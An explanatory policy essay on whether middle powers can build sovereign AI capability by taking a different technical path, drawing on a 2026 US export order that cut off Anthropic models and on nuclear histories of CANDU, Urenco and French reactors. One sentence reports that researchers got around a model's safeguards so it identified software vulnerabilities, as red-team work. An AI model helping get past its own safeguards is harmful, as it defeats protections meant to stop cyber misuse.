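# Can middle powers gain sovereign AI capability by choosing a different technical path?

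## Why middle powers want their own AI

American and Chinese companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and most other countries rent or download what those companies offer. Middle powers, as policy writers use the term, are countries other than the United States and China with substantial wealth, talent or industry, such as Canada, France, Japan, South Korea or the United Kingdom. The group has no settled membership. The Astralis Foundation's call for research proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, names ten countries, including Switzerland and Singapore, and adds blocs like the EU. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, instead groups the EU with the United States and China, because its member states collectively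 lead in every layer of the technology except computing hardware.

Many of these governments want sovereign AI capability, which is the ability to build, run or keep using capable AI when a foreign government or company withdraws access. They could try to get it by doing what the American firms do on a smaller budget, or by choosing a different technical path. A technical path is the basic method of making a technology work. Diesel and petrol engines, for example, are different technical paths, but improving a petrol engine doesn't change its path. The leader's path is the method that the leading country or firms use.

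Several smaller states gained some independence in nuclear power, aircraft and rockets by leaving the leader's path. Canada, for example, developed CANDU, a reactor that needs no enriched uranium. Other states paid to build the leader's design under licence and gradually took over its parts and engineering. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, observes that some governments are now betting on new technological directions in AI too. It is still unclear whether such a bet can work for AI, but the events of 2026 made the reasons for trying much more concrete.

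### The cut-off of June 2026

In early April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic did not want to release the model generally until it had better safeguards against misuse, so it limited access to a closed programme, Project Glasswing, whose members used the model to scan and repair their own code. On 2 June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations from more than fifteen countries. Many of these organisations ran power, water, healthcare or communications systems. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal reported that the countries included Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India. The EU was negotiating separately and received its own offer in early June.

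Anthropic then released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both share the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of Glasswing members.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, the US government sent the company an export control order. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

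The allies lost access over a matter that did not involve them. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested weaker models on the same material, they could find those vulnerabilities too, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But whether or not the result was sound, a foreign ministry or power company could not have used it, because it had no notice of the order and no standing to contest it.

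ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned on the Friday that it would not get access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Existing members could keep using the older Mythos Preview, though it was unclear how Anthropic decided who kept it. So for a few weeks a foreign organisation's access depended on a US order and, where the order left room, on one company's discretion.

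Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, a limit it said the government had requested (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The government had approved all of the roughly 20 companies in the group, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected that this arrangement should not become the long-term default. Winter-Levy and co-authors write that the administration appeared to "strong-arm" the company. The same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of approved organisations, all American.

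Washington lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, and GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July. Mythos 5 returned on unequal terms. ENISA got it after months of wrangling, but Techzine, a Dutch technology publication, reported that the agency still lacked the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been among the first outside the United States to test the original model, also lacked Mythos 5.1, according to an insider.

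The interruption did little damage. Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days, but Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a country that only wanted a good general assistant could wait. Losing access is more serious for cyber defence. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as strong as Mythos within six to twelve months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. A hospital system that loses its defensive tool during that period faces attackers who are not bound by the order.

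The rules are also still unclear to other countries. The administration had not published its framework for new models by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A comment from the London think tank Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), describes talk at the G7 of a "trusted partners" scheme that would give only certain countries the most advanced systems. An ally inside such a scheme would be better off than one outside it, but its access to American AI would still depend on US permission.

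### Degrees of independence

Governments use "sovereignty" loosely. Researchers at Chatham House define sovereign AI as a country's ability to "influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests". A country that buys all its AI from abroad on good terms could arguably meet that standard. The events of June 2026 tested only what still works after the supplier stops supplying.

Sovereign AI capability comes in degrees. The lowest level is a usable fallback. A country downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, and keeps it on machines at home with people who can maintain it. If a foreign company then closes its service, ministries and hospitals can carry on with a somewhat weaker tool. With more skill and computing power, the country can adapt such models to its own languages and laws. The next level is training a model from scratch on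 imported chips, and then training a new one every year to stay near the best. At the highest level, a country would own every layer, from the minerals and electricity through the chips to the finished model.

Owning part of the infrastructure does not always move a country up this scale. Tanner and colleagues describe a 2024 deal between Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 in which the United Arab Emirates kept ownership of the physical infrastructure, but Microsoft took operational control and runs the cloud services. Microsoft also makes many of the decisions about security and compliance. A country that hosts American chips has to consider American rules on who may use them remotely. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export control bureau announced a rule to stop customers from getting around its restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

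Nobody reaches the top of the scale, and Tanner and colleagues call owning the full stack "structurally infeasible" for almost any country. They examine each layer of AI and find that most contain a chokepoint, something others need that only one or a few suppliers can provide.

| Layer | Who holds it | What others risk |
|---|---|---|
| Critical minerals | China, for processing and refining | Export controls, price swings |
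| Chip design | United States | Export controls |
| Advanced chip manufacture | Taiwan | Disruption in a single country |
| Memory chips | South Korea | Shortages, long lead times |
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands and Japan | Dependence on a single firm for the most advanced machines |
| Cloud platforms | United States, with China serving itself | High switching costs, foreign legal reach |
| Training of the largest models | United States and China | Loss of access, little independent testing |

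Economies of scale make this worse, because a country that duplicates all of these industries pays several times over for worse products. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion and extends it to the superpowers, which also depend on foreign suppliers. It recommends that middle powers specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, pool sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC all fund Brookings, which states that donations do not influence its findings. The claim about chokepoints is easy to check independently, though, and it looks right.

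The fact that no country can own everything tells us little about how much a country gains from owning something. The list of chokepoints also depends partly on how companies build AI today, and a method that needed fewer or different chips would change it. Tanner and colleagues themselves mention support for "alternative architectures" among the remedies for dependence on hardware.

### How the leaders train a model

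A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models start out as language models. A developer builds a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and trains it on text that software has split into short pieces called tokens. For each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers then train the model on example tasks and on graded attempts at problems to teach it to follow instructions and write working code.

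The first stage of training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the guess and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion tokens, so its training took around 3 × 10²³ operations. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need ten years for that. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are near 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the same chip more than six hundred years. Ten thousand such chips would need a little over three weeks if they all ran at full speed and never waited for one another, but in practice they do wait, so training takes longer.

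Developers need computing power, or compute, for more than the final training run. Researchers use a great deal of it on failed experiments, and answering customers' questions takes more. That is why the European Commission has planned sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each for training frontier models, at an estimated cost of 20 billion euros. Europe would still be dependent, because most of the chips would be American designs made in Taiwan, and any country that follows the leader's technical path relies on the same supply chain.

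### Following, skipping and creating

Economists studied the choice between copying technology leaders and taking a different path long before AI made it urgent. Keun Lee and Chaisung Lim's *Technological Regimes, Catching-up and Leapfrogging* (2001) compared six South Korean industries and found that latecomers had caught up in three ways.

Path-following means going through the same stages as the leaders, only faster. Korean consumer electronics firms, for example, began by assembling foreign designs from imported parts, then learned to make the parts and eventually their own designs, much as Japanese companies had done before them. Copying technology under license is also path-following.

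Path-skipping means following the leader's path but leaving out some of the stages. When Samsung began making memory chips in the early 1980s, it skipped the small early generations and started with a 64-kilobit chip, using a design it bought from Micron, an American firm.

Path-creating means developing a method that the leaders have not settled on. In the early 1990s most mobile phone networks were analogue, and Europe was moving to a digital standard called GSM. South Korea instead chose CDMA, which lets many calls share the same frequencies by giving each its own code. No country had yet run a large commercial CDMA network.

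Even so, it was Qualcomm, a small Californian company, that had worked out how to use CDMA for mobile phones, and it needed a partner to turn it into a product. Lee and Lim also found that firms tend to create a new path after following an existing one for some time, because that is how they acquire the engineers. In the Korean cases, a new path did not spare firms the work of mastering the old one, though governments sometimes talk as if a new path in AI would.

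### Why a path becomes hard to leave

A better method can still lose the market to a worse one. Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) examines how one type of reactor came to dominate the world market. In the 1950s, engineers could cool a reactor and slow its neutrons with ordinary "light" water, with heavy water (which contains a heavier form of hydrogen), or with gas and graphite, and nobody knew which would produce the cheapest electricity.

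The US Navy unintentionally determined which reactor design would dominate civilian nuclear power. It wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine, and under Captain Hyman Rickover it chose light water. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, was launched in 1954. When the US government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, Rickover's team and the contractor Westinghouse had the experience to build it, and the station they opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 also used light water. In the 1960s, Westinghouse and General Electric offered utilities complete plants at a fixed price and lost money on them. Each plant gave the builders more experience and made the next buyer more confident in light water. By the time other designs were ready for the market, they could not catch up.

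Economists call this lock-in, meaning that a method dominates a field because skills, suppliers and customers have gathered around it, whether or not it is the best. Cowan thought that light water was probably inferior to its rivals. This is hard to prove, because the rivals never received the same money or had as many plants to learn from, so nobody knows how good they would have become. But lock-in can happen even if the winning method is not inferior. Light water's small early advantage, won for reasons that had little to do with electricity, grew with each sale.

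AI shows signs of the same thing. The main software frameworks for machine learning come from American companies and work best with particular chips, and Tanner and colleagues warn that this close fit raises the cost of switching. A middle power that tries an unusual approach will find few engineers trained in it, no cheap parts, and nervous first customers. But if today's method owes some of its dominance to an early lead, the leaders may have left a good alternative undeveloped.

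### Five questions for each case

Reactors, airliners and language models are very different technologies, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each. Five questions are enough, and Korea's mobile phones can serve as a test case.

1. **Which constraint did the path remove?** Foreign firms, above all Motorola, led the Korean market for analogue phones. With CDMA, Korean manufacturers could start level with everyone else.
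2. **Which dependence remained?** Qualcomm held the key patents and supplied the core chips, and Korean companies paid it a royalty on their phones. Korea had exchanged several foreign suppliers for one.
3. **What did it cost in money and years?** It took about five years from the agreement between Qualcomm and a Korean government research institute in 1991 to commercial service in 1996. The state and the manufacturers shared the expense.
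4. **Who bought the result?** Korean network operators did, because the government had made CDMA the national standard. Exports came later.
5. **What expertise and leverage did it leave?** Samsung and LG gained engineers who could design phones for any standard. They gained much less power over Qualcomm, whose technology they still needed.

Most national projects may fail on the fourth question, which is easy to forget. CDMA had a guaranteed home market from the start, while a national AI model has to compete immediately with foreign services that its citizens already use. A project that looks like a failure on the other questions can still be worthwhile on the fifth, because a country may abandon a product but keep the people who learned to build it.

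## Reactors and fuel without American enrichment

Most nuclear power stations cannot run on natural uranium. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the kind of atom whose splitting keeps a reactor going, and the light-water reactors that dominate the market need fuel with 3 to 5%. Enrichment raises that share. Until 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on enrichment, according to the Laka Foundation's *URENCO 1970‒2020* (2020), a critical history from a Dutch documentation centre. For a middle power on the Western side, buying a light-water reactor usually meant buying American fuel for as long as the reactor ran.

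Canada avoided depending on American enrichment by building CANDU reactors, which run on natural uranium. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands accepted that their reactors would need enriched uranium and founded Urenco to produce it.

### Why heavy water and small tubes suited Canada

Canada's reactor grew out of a wartime assignment. Britain moved its atomic project from Cambridge to Montreal during the Second World War, and its scientists brought a large stock of heavy water that had been smuggled out of occupied France, according to Physics Today's *Canada's nuclear future brightens* (2021). *The Canadian Nuclear Power Industry* (Nixon, 1993), a study for Canada's Library of Parliament, recounts that a joint American, British and Canadian committee decided in April 1944 that Canada should build a heavy-water reactor. By September 1945 the laboratory at Chalk River, Ontario, had the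 first working reactor outside the United States. When Canada later decided to generate electricity with heavy-water reactors, it already had the engineers because it had worked inside the leading countries' own project.

The Canadian government stayed with heavy water because it wanted a system independent of the Americans and did not want to pay for an enrichment plant, according to *CANDU or CANDON'T* (Bratt, 1998), a history of Canada's reactor exports.

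When a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Slower neutrons do this much better, and water is good at slowing them down. But ordinary water also absorbs so many neutrons that a reactor using it cannot sustain a chain reaction on natural uranium. Heavy water absorbs far fewer, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium. Canada had large uranium deposits, so Canadians could mine and make the fuel for such a reactor themselves.

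A reactor's cooling water must be kept under great pressure to stay liquid at high temperature. Light-water designs put the whole core inside one enormous steel vessel, which Canadian industry could not make. CANDU, short for Canada Deuterium Uranium, instead runs several hundred narrow tubes through an unpressurised tank of heavy water. Each tube holds its own fuel and pressurised water, and Canadian factories could make the tubes.

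Colin Hunt of the Canadian Nuclear Society told Physics Today that the design stemmed in large part from the inability to make large castings. That explains the use of tubes but probably not the choice of fuel. According to the Canadian Nuclear FAQ, the engineers had started building a version with a pressure vessel but dropped it once new zirconium alloys made tubes practical. The decision to avoid enrichment came first, and the tubes then let Canada make nearly everything else at home.

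The tubes also let operators add fresh fuel to one while the others keep running, whereas a light-water reactor has to stop every 12 to 18 months to refuel.

A CANDU cost more to build than a light-water reactor of similar size, though its fuel was cheaper. Much of the difference came from the heavy water, which makes up only 0.015% of ordinary water and is expensive to separate. In 1988 a kilogram cost about C$550, and Nixon reports that the first filling was expected to account for almost 14% of the capital cost of the Darlington station near Toronto. Canada had avoided enriching uranium, but producing heavy water was also difficult. Its first large heavy-water plant, at Glace Bay in Nova Scotia, failed before it produced anything, and the government had to pay to rebuild it.

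### Douglas Point, Pickering and the home market

The federal government set up Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state company, in 1952 to develop civilian uses of nuclear energy. AECL designed a 22-megawatt prototype with Ontario Hydro, the provincial electricity company, and Canadian General Electric. The prototype started in 1962. By then, builders were working on a 200-megawatt station at Douglas Point on Lake Huron, which had been approved in 1959, before its design was finished. Part of its purpose was to learn what a full-scale plant would cost.

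Douglas Point began commercial operation in 1968. The first of four 500-megawatt reactors at Pickering, near Toronto, followed in 1971, about nineteen years after AECL's founding and twenty-seven after the wartime committee's decision. When completed, Pickering was the largest nuclear station in the world.

Ontario Hydro's repeated orders made this possible. The utility had helped design the reactor and wanted large stations close to Toronto. Of the 22 power reactors with Canadian licences in 1993, 20 were in Ontario, where they produced half the electricity. Quebec and New Brunswick had one each. Ontario Hydro therefore served as the home market, much as Korean network operators did for CDMA phones.

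The reactors ran well for a long time. Nixon compares countries by lifetime load factor, the electricity reactors produce as a share of what they would produce running constantly at full power. Canada's figure was 73.7%, against 61.5% for the United States and 63.1% for France. Refuelling without a shutdown inflates Canada's figure a little, but its different technical path had clearly not left it with worse reactors.

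However, Canada had to deal with its reactors' faults on its own. In 1983 a pressure tube burst at Pickering after 11 years of service, although engineers had expected the tubes to last 15 to 20. The alloy had absorbed more hydrogen than expected, sagging tubes had touched cooler metal, and cracks had formed. Replacing the tubes in the first two reactors cost C$402 million, and each reactor out of action cost another C$200,000 or more a day in replacement power. No country with light-water reactors had experienced this failure, so Canada had to diagnose it and develop the repair itself. The estimated cost of Darlington, the last of the big stations, was C$7.4 billion in 1981, but it rose to C$13.8 billion, mostly for ordinary reasons such as delay and interest. In 1997 Ontario Hydro began shutting down more than a third of its reactors.

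By Bratt's figures, federal research subsidies to AECL totaled C$4.4 billion between 1952 and 1997, in 1997 dollars. Only about C$650 million of that came before 1970, and the other 85% came after the engineers had proved the design. The money also funded AECL's research on medicine and waste, so not all of it went to CANDU. Still, the pattern suggests that inventing a separate path was much cheaper than maintaining it for decades with no other country sharing the cost.

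### Selling CANDU abroad

Exports were supposed to help cover that cost. Canada sold twelve power reactors to six countries, in a market where light-water reactors were already established.

| Buyer | Power reactors | Year of order | Canadian loans committed (C$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2 | 1963, 1966 | 34 |
| Pakistan | 1 | 1965 | 47 |
| Argentina | 1 | 1973 | 200 |
| South Korea | 4 | 1973, 1990, 1992 (two) | 560, for the first only |
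| Romania | 2 | 1978, 1982 | 2,178 |
| China | 2 | 1996 | 1,500 |

The dates and loans come from Bratt. Canada also supplied research reactors to India and Taiwan. By August 1997, seven reactors exported by Canada were running, 11% of the world's exported total, compared with 43 exported by the United States.

Most buyers needed Canadian credit, and some of the deals were bad. Canada's loan to Argentina capped the inflation it would cover, Argentine inflation reached 300%, and Canada lost more than C$130 million on the project. Bratt also reports that AECL spent C$4 million on bribes to Argentine officials, and that more than C$8 million of an agent's fee went to bribing Korean officials. When Romania ran out of money in the early 1980s, Ottawa suspended its loans after paying out C$320 million, and the first reactor did not start until 1996. The Korean orders of the 1990s were much better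 deals. They needed no subsidised loans, and Bratt thinks they probably saved the Canadian industry, which had not sold a reactor abroad for a decade.

AECL also tried hard to sell CANDU to Britain and failed. The historian Robert Bothwell told Physics Today that a British purchase would probably have turned CANDU into a joint venture, and that it might then have become the world's dominant reactor. Nobody can test these claims, but the joint venture is plausible. A second rich country would have shared the research costs, and Canada never found one.

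### India's test of 1974

Canada's first reactor export had the worst result. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with the CIRUS research reactor. It wanted a foreign sale to prove its technology, and it preferred that India work with it rather than the Soviet Union. The agreement's only protection was a clause stating that the reactor was for peaceful purposes. Officials knew this was weak, but those on the commercial side argued that India would otherwise go to another supplier. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using Canadian technology and fuel.

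Canada then made its export rules much stricter, and from 1976 it sold reactors only to states that had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepted international inspection of their whole nuclear programme. It ended nuclear cooperation with India and Pakistan, and renegotiated its agreements with South Korea and Argentina. It immediately lost contracts for heavy water, a turbine generator and a fuel factory, and Argentina gave its next reactor order, in 1979, to a West German company. India continued without Canada and has since built more than a dozen reactors of a design derived from CANDU.

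Canada's technical path partly explains why it was hard to enforce buyers' promises about how they would use its reactors. A supplier of enriched fuel can stop deliveries when a customer breaks a promise. CANDU appealed to Canada and its customers largely because a reactor's owner needed no such supplier, so Canada had less to withhold once the reactor was running.

Canada also suspended uranium shipments to Japan and the European Community while it renegotiated the terms, though neither had anything to do with India's test. Canadian ministers had good reasons, but the suspension must have looked to Tokyo much as Washington's order on Anthropic's models looked to American allies in June 2026. A country that no longer relied on American enrichment still needed a uranium supplier.

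### What the path did for nuclear safety

In December 1952 the NRX research reactor at Chalk River partly melted down in the world's first major nuclear accident. Canadian engineers concluded that the equipment that shuts a reactor down has to be separate from the equipment that runs it, and this became a basic rule of CANDU design.

Canada set up a nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, in 1946. The board at first only advised the government, but it later came to supervise the industry. By the 1990s it was willing to inconvenience operators. When the pressure tubes at the Bruce station on Lake Huron showed unexpected wear, the board extended the station's licence by six months instead of the usual two years, to give the operators time to explain the wear. When Ontario Hydro found a flaw in its own accident analysis, all the Bruce reactors had to cut their output to 60% or less,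 at great expense.

The third asset is a network, now called Conexus, through which all CANDU operators can learn from one another's operating experience. CANDU owners need this exchange more than owners of light-water reactors do, because they have at most a few dozen similar machines to learn from instead of hundreds.

Natural Resources Canada (2026) describes the present regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, as among the most credible in the world. The ministry is trying to sell reactors, so this is partly advertising. Better evidence is that the commission reviewed a new type of American reactor for Ontario and licensed its construction before any other country had built one, even though most of its experience was with CANDU, a quite different design. Reactor research also left Canada with skills outside electricity. Before it closed in 2018, a single reactor at Chalk River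 at times made more than half the world's supply of the raw material for the most widely used medical isotope.

### The sale of 2011 and the return of enriched fuel

By the late 2000s AECL had few new orders and was losing money on repair contracts. In 2011 the federal government sold AECL's commercial reactor business to SNC-Lavalin, a Montreal engineering company now called AtkinsRéalis, for C$15 million and a share of future royalties. That is very little compared with more than C$4 billion of research subsidies, though the comparison is a little unfair because the government kept the laboratories and the ownership of the CANDU designs, which AtkinsRéalis uses under an exclusive licence. The government also kept old liabilities. Still, a buyer who expected many new reactors would surely have paid more.

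CANDU reactors freed Canada from enrichment, but they depend on heavy water. Canada's last heavy-water plants closed in the 1990s, when nobody in the country was ordering reactors. The closures hardly affected existing stations, which mostly need topping up. A new CANDU needs a full first load, though, and Natural Resources Canada now lists heavy water among the supplies a new building programme would have to secure, possibly with help from other countries.

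Ontario has since chosen a design that needs enriched fuel for its next reactor. In 2020 Ontario Power Generation, the successor to Ontario Hydro's generating business, had three finalists for a small reactor at Darlington, and all three used enriched fuel. SNC-Lavalin had drawn up a small heavy-water reactor, but it was not a finalist. Ontario Power Generation chose the BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt light-water reactor from GE Hitachi, which is now under construction and will be the first small modular reactor in the G7. Canada will have to import enriched fuel for it, and some contracts with American and European suppliers, including the enricher Urenco, are already in place.

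Ontario chose a light-water design, although Canada has a working alternative, because it wanted a small unit that other provinces and countries might also buy. Light-water reactors share parts, fuel suppliers and future customers with most of the world. In *How Canada Can Become a Nuclear Superpower*, published in Maclean's, Chris Keefer argues that American vendors are using Ontario to take the risk out of their own designs while keeping the intellectual property and even the fuel manufacture at home. Keefer, a physician who co-founded a group that campaigns for nuclear power, wants a dozen or more new CANDUs. He is right about the fuel, whether or not the rest of his argument holds. One small station needs only modest amounts, but they will grow if Ontario's choice becomes the standard one.

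In June 2026 the federal government published a Nuclear Energy Strategy that tries to keep both options open. These are its main aims:

- a modernised CANDU design, competitive on cost, by 2030
- up to ten new large reactors in Canada, with two under construction by 2035 and five more planned or in development by 2040
- CANDU sales in at least four new countries by 2040, after completing the current work in Romania
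- secure fuel supplies for every reactor in Canada by 2032, including enrichment by allied countries
- a small Canadian-controlled reactor for military sites and remote places, demonstrated by 2035

Canada is looking to build up to 10 new nuclear reactors, which an official told reporters could cost more than C$100 billion (Murray, Canadian Press, 2026). That is a large sum for a technology that now supplies about 13% of the country's electricity, from 17 reactors (Government of Canada, 2026).

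The ten large reactors need not be CANDUs. The provinces decide what to build, and Canadian companies also own Westinghouse, whose AP1000 is a light-water design. Ottawa has promised to "preserve the sovereign capacity to independently build, operate, and decommission reactors" whatever the provinces choose. If they choose foreign technology, Ottawa expects them to plan for restrictions on exports, fuel fabrication and technical support. It is still considering whether Canada should have its own enrichment plant, an expense that CANDU was meant to avoid.

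### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been working on the gas centrifuge, a different enrichment method from the one used in the big American plants. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, they drew up a declaration of principles in November 1968, and their ministers agreed in London in March 1969 to form a joint company. They signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970.

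The treaty, reprinted in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), has several terms relevant to sharing a technology today. Each country had the right to an equal stake. A committee with one representative from each country decided by unanimous vote on exports, licences, the sites of major plants and any transfer of know-how outside the three countries. No country could exploit the method commercially on its own, and a government that wanted to start new commercial research had to offer it to the joint company first.

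Each country also got a claim on the product. The company had to do its best to fill every order from customers in the three countries, even if this meant building more capacity. If it lacked the money, it still had to fill the order once the customer's country provided whatever finance the others would not. The treaty went well beyond a normal supply contract, because a partner's change of mind could not cut off a member's fuel. Any member could leave after ten years with a year's notice, but it remained bound by the duties on secrecy and non-proliferation.

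Requiring unanimity slows decisions, and disputes among the three governments could easily have destroyed the company. But they had strong reasons to cooperate. No single country had to pay for the whole industry, and a purely West German enrichment plant would probably have alarmed the country's neighbours only 25 years after the war. The need for a supplier outside the US soon became more obvious. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission ran short of capacity and stopped signing new enrichment contracts.

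### Why the other method won

The American plants used an older method, gaseous diffusion, which took about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit, the industry's measure of enrichment. Modern centrifuge plants take about 50, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. When the three European countries started, the Americans were already running diffusion at vast scale in plants they had paid for long before, so a European copy would have had higher costs. The centrifuge let the Europeans compete without matching American scale, and it let them start small. The treaty's first stage was 350,000 units a year, about 2% of Urenco's current capacity.

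Urenco's four plants have a total capacity of 17.2 million units a year, a little over a quarter of the world total, which the World Nuclear University (2025) puts at about 63.3 million. Russia has the largest share, at more than 40%, and China's is growing fast. The same figures show the capacity of the American company that inherited the government's diffusion plants falling from 10.3 million units a year to zero. France also built a large diffusion plant and later gave it up. Its state company Areva adopted Urenco's process under a treaty published by the UK government, and the two companies set up a joint venture to develop the technology. Urenco and Areva's successor now have nearly all the commercial capacity outside Russia and China.

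CANDU removed Canada's need for enrichment, but that mattered little to utilities elsewhere that could buy enriched fuel on good terms. Urenco sold the same product as the Americans, for the same reactors, at a lower running cost, so customers could switch without changing their power stations. That is probably the main reason Urenco now has more than 50 customers in over 20 countries, while CANDU has not been sold to a new country since China in 1996.

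### The theft of the 1970s

The members had promised one another that nothing from the partnership would help a state without nuclear weapons to get them. That promise failed within about five years. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge project, and went home at the end of 1975 with design information and knowledge of the suppliers. He went on to lead the enrichment programme for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and later ran a network that sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in absentia of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had not properly reached him.

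This did much more harm than any loss in Urenco's accounts, mostly to other countries. It is hard to say how much to blame on the choice of path, since an American plant could have had a thief too. But by 1975 three countries, their contractors and their contractors' suppliers all had pieces of a technology that very few people had had access to before, and it was only as secure as the weakest of them. Canada, by contrast, handed over its reactor openly, under an agreement that it had not made strict enough.

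### The plant in New Mexico

Since then Urenco has guarded its technology more closely. Countries that host its plants, now including the United States, do not get access to it.

Urenco began building a plant at Eunice, New Mexico, in 2006 and started production there in June 2010 (World Nuclear News, *Urenco to build new US enrichment plant capacity*). It is the only commercial enrichment plant in the country and can meet about a third of the needs of American power reactors. The three European governments had to sign a separate treaty with the United States before the technology could go there. The US government regulates the plant but does not manage it. In June 2026 Urenco announced that it would expand the site by nearly 50% (Urenco, 2026), and the US energy secretary attended the groundbreaking. The company's total investment there will pass $8 billion, and its chief executive says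 none of this has been public money (World Nuclear News, *Urenco breaks ground for new enrichment capacity*).

So the United States now depends partly on the three European countries that set out to escape its monopoly. That dependence will grow in January 2028, when a complete American ban on Russian enriched uranium takes effect.

The leverage has limits because Urenco also needs America. Urenco's *2025 Annual Results Presentation* (2026) shows that North America brought in €1,057 million of the company's €2,096 million revenue, and a quarter of its capacity is in the United States and subject to American law. Washington is also paying to rebuild its own enrichment industry, and Urenco received nothing in the latest round of awards.

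## The leader's reactor built under licence

Unlike Canada, France and South Korea learned to design power reactors by building American light-water reactors under licence, and both now export their own designs. France already had a reactor that needed no enriched fuel, but gave it up to copy Westinghouse's. South Korea started with no reactor industry. It is now also using the leaders' method to build national AI models.

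### France drops its own reactor

In the 1950s the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), France's state atomic research body, developed reactors that used natural uranium as fuel, graphite to slow the neutrons and carbon dioxide gas to carry away the heat. Graphite, like the heavy water in Canada's CANDU reactors, absorbs few neutrons, so the reactors did not need enriched uranium from the United States. They also produced plutonium for French nuclear weapons.

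By 1969 France had spent more than 100 billion francs (about $20 billion in 2008 money) on nuclear research, excluding military spending, according to *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009). This had produced three commercial reactors, with a combined output of about one large reactor today.

Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned utility that had to run these reactors, wanted a different design. Gas carries heat less well than water, so a gas-graphite core is very large for the power it produces. American companies were already selling much larger light-water reactors, and EDF expected them to make cheaper electricity. The CEA defended its own design, and President Charles de Gaulle did not want France to rely on American technology. But de Gaulle resigned in April 1969, and in November the government of his successor, Georges Pompidou,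 chose light water. A few weeks earlier, a fuel-loading error had melted some of the fuel in the new gas-graphite reactor at Saint-Laurent. Grubler dates the end of the quarrel to 1970 and attributes it to EDF's wish for larger units and the fading of the anti-American stance.

Light-water reactors brought back the need for enriched fuel. France met that need with Eurodif, a diffusion plant that eventually used all the electricity from three reactors.

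### Fifty-eight reactors in six series

Framatome, an engineering company partly owned by Westinghouse, which had a large stake, held the French licence for Westinghouse's pressurised-water reactor. EDF initially ordered two reactors of a General Electric design as well, but settled on Westinghouse's alone in 1975–76. By then the 1973 oil crisis had made nuclear power a national priority, and Prime Minister Pierre Messmer had announced plans to order about 13 gigawatts of capacity within two years.

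France modelled its 900-megawatt reactors on the American plants at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania and later North Anna in Virginia, and its first 1,300-megawatt reactors on South Texas. EDF managed construction itself with thousands of its own engineers, and refused to alter a design in the middle of a series. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the company, recalled telling engineers with a clever improvement that "this will be for the next series, but right now, we change nothing".

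| Series | Design | Reactors | Average months to build | Average cost (2010 euros per kilowatt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | Westinghouse licence, 900 MW | 6 | 63 | 870 |
| CP1 | Same | 18 | 65 | 1,070 |
| CP2 | Same | 10 | 67 | 1,120 |
| P4 | Westinghouse licence, 1,300 MW | 8 | 78 | 1,280 |
| P'4 | Westinghouse design with more French engineering | 12 | 90 | 1,220 |
| N4 | New French design, 1,500 MW | 4 | 126 | 1,440 |

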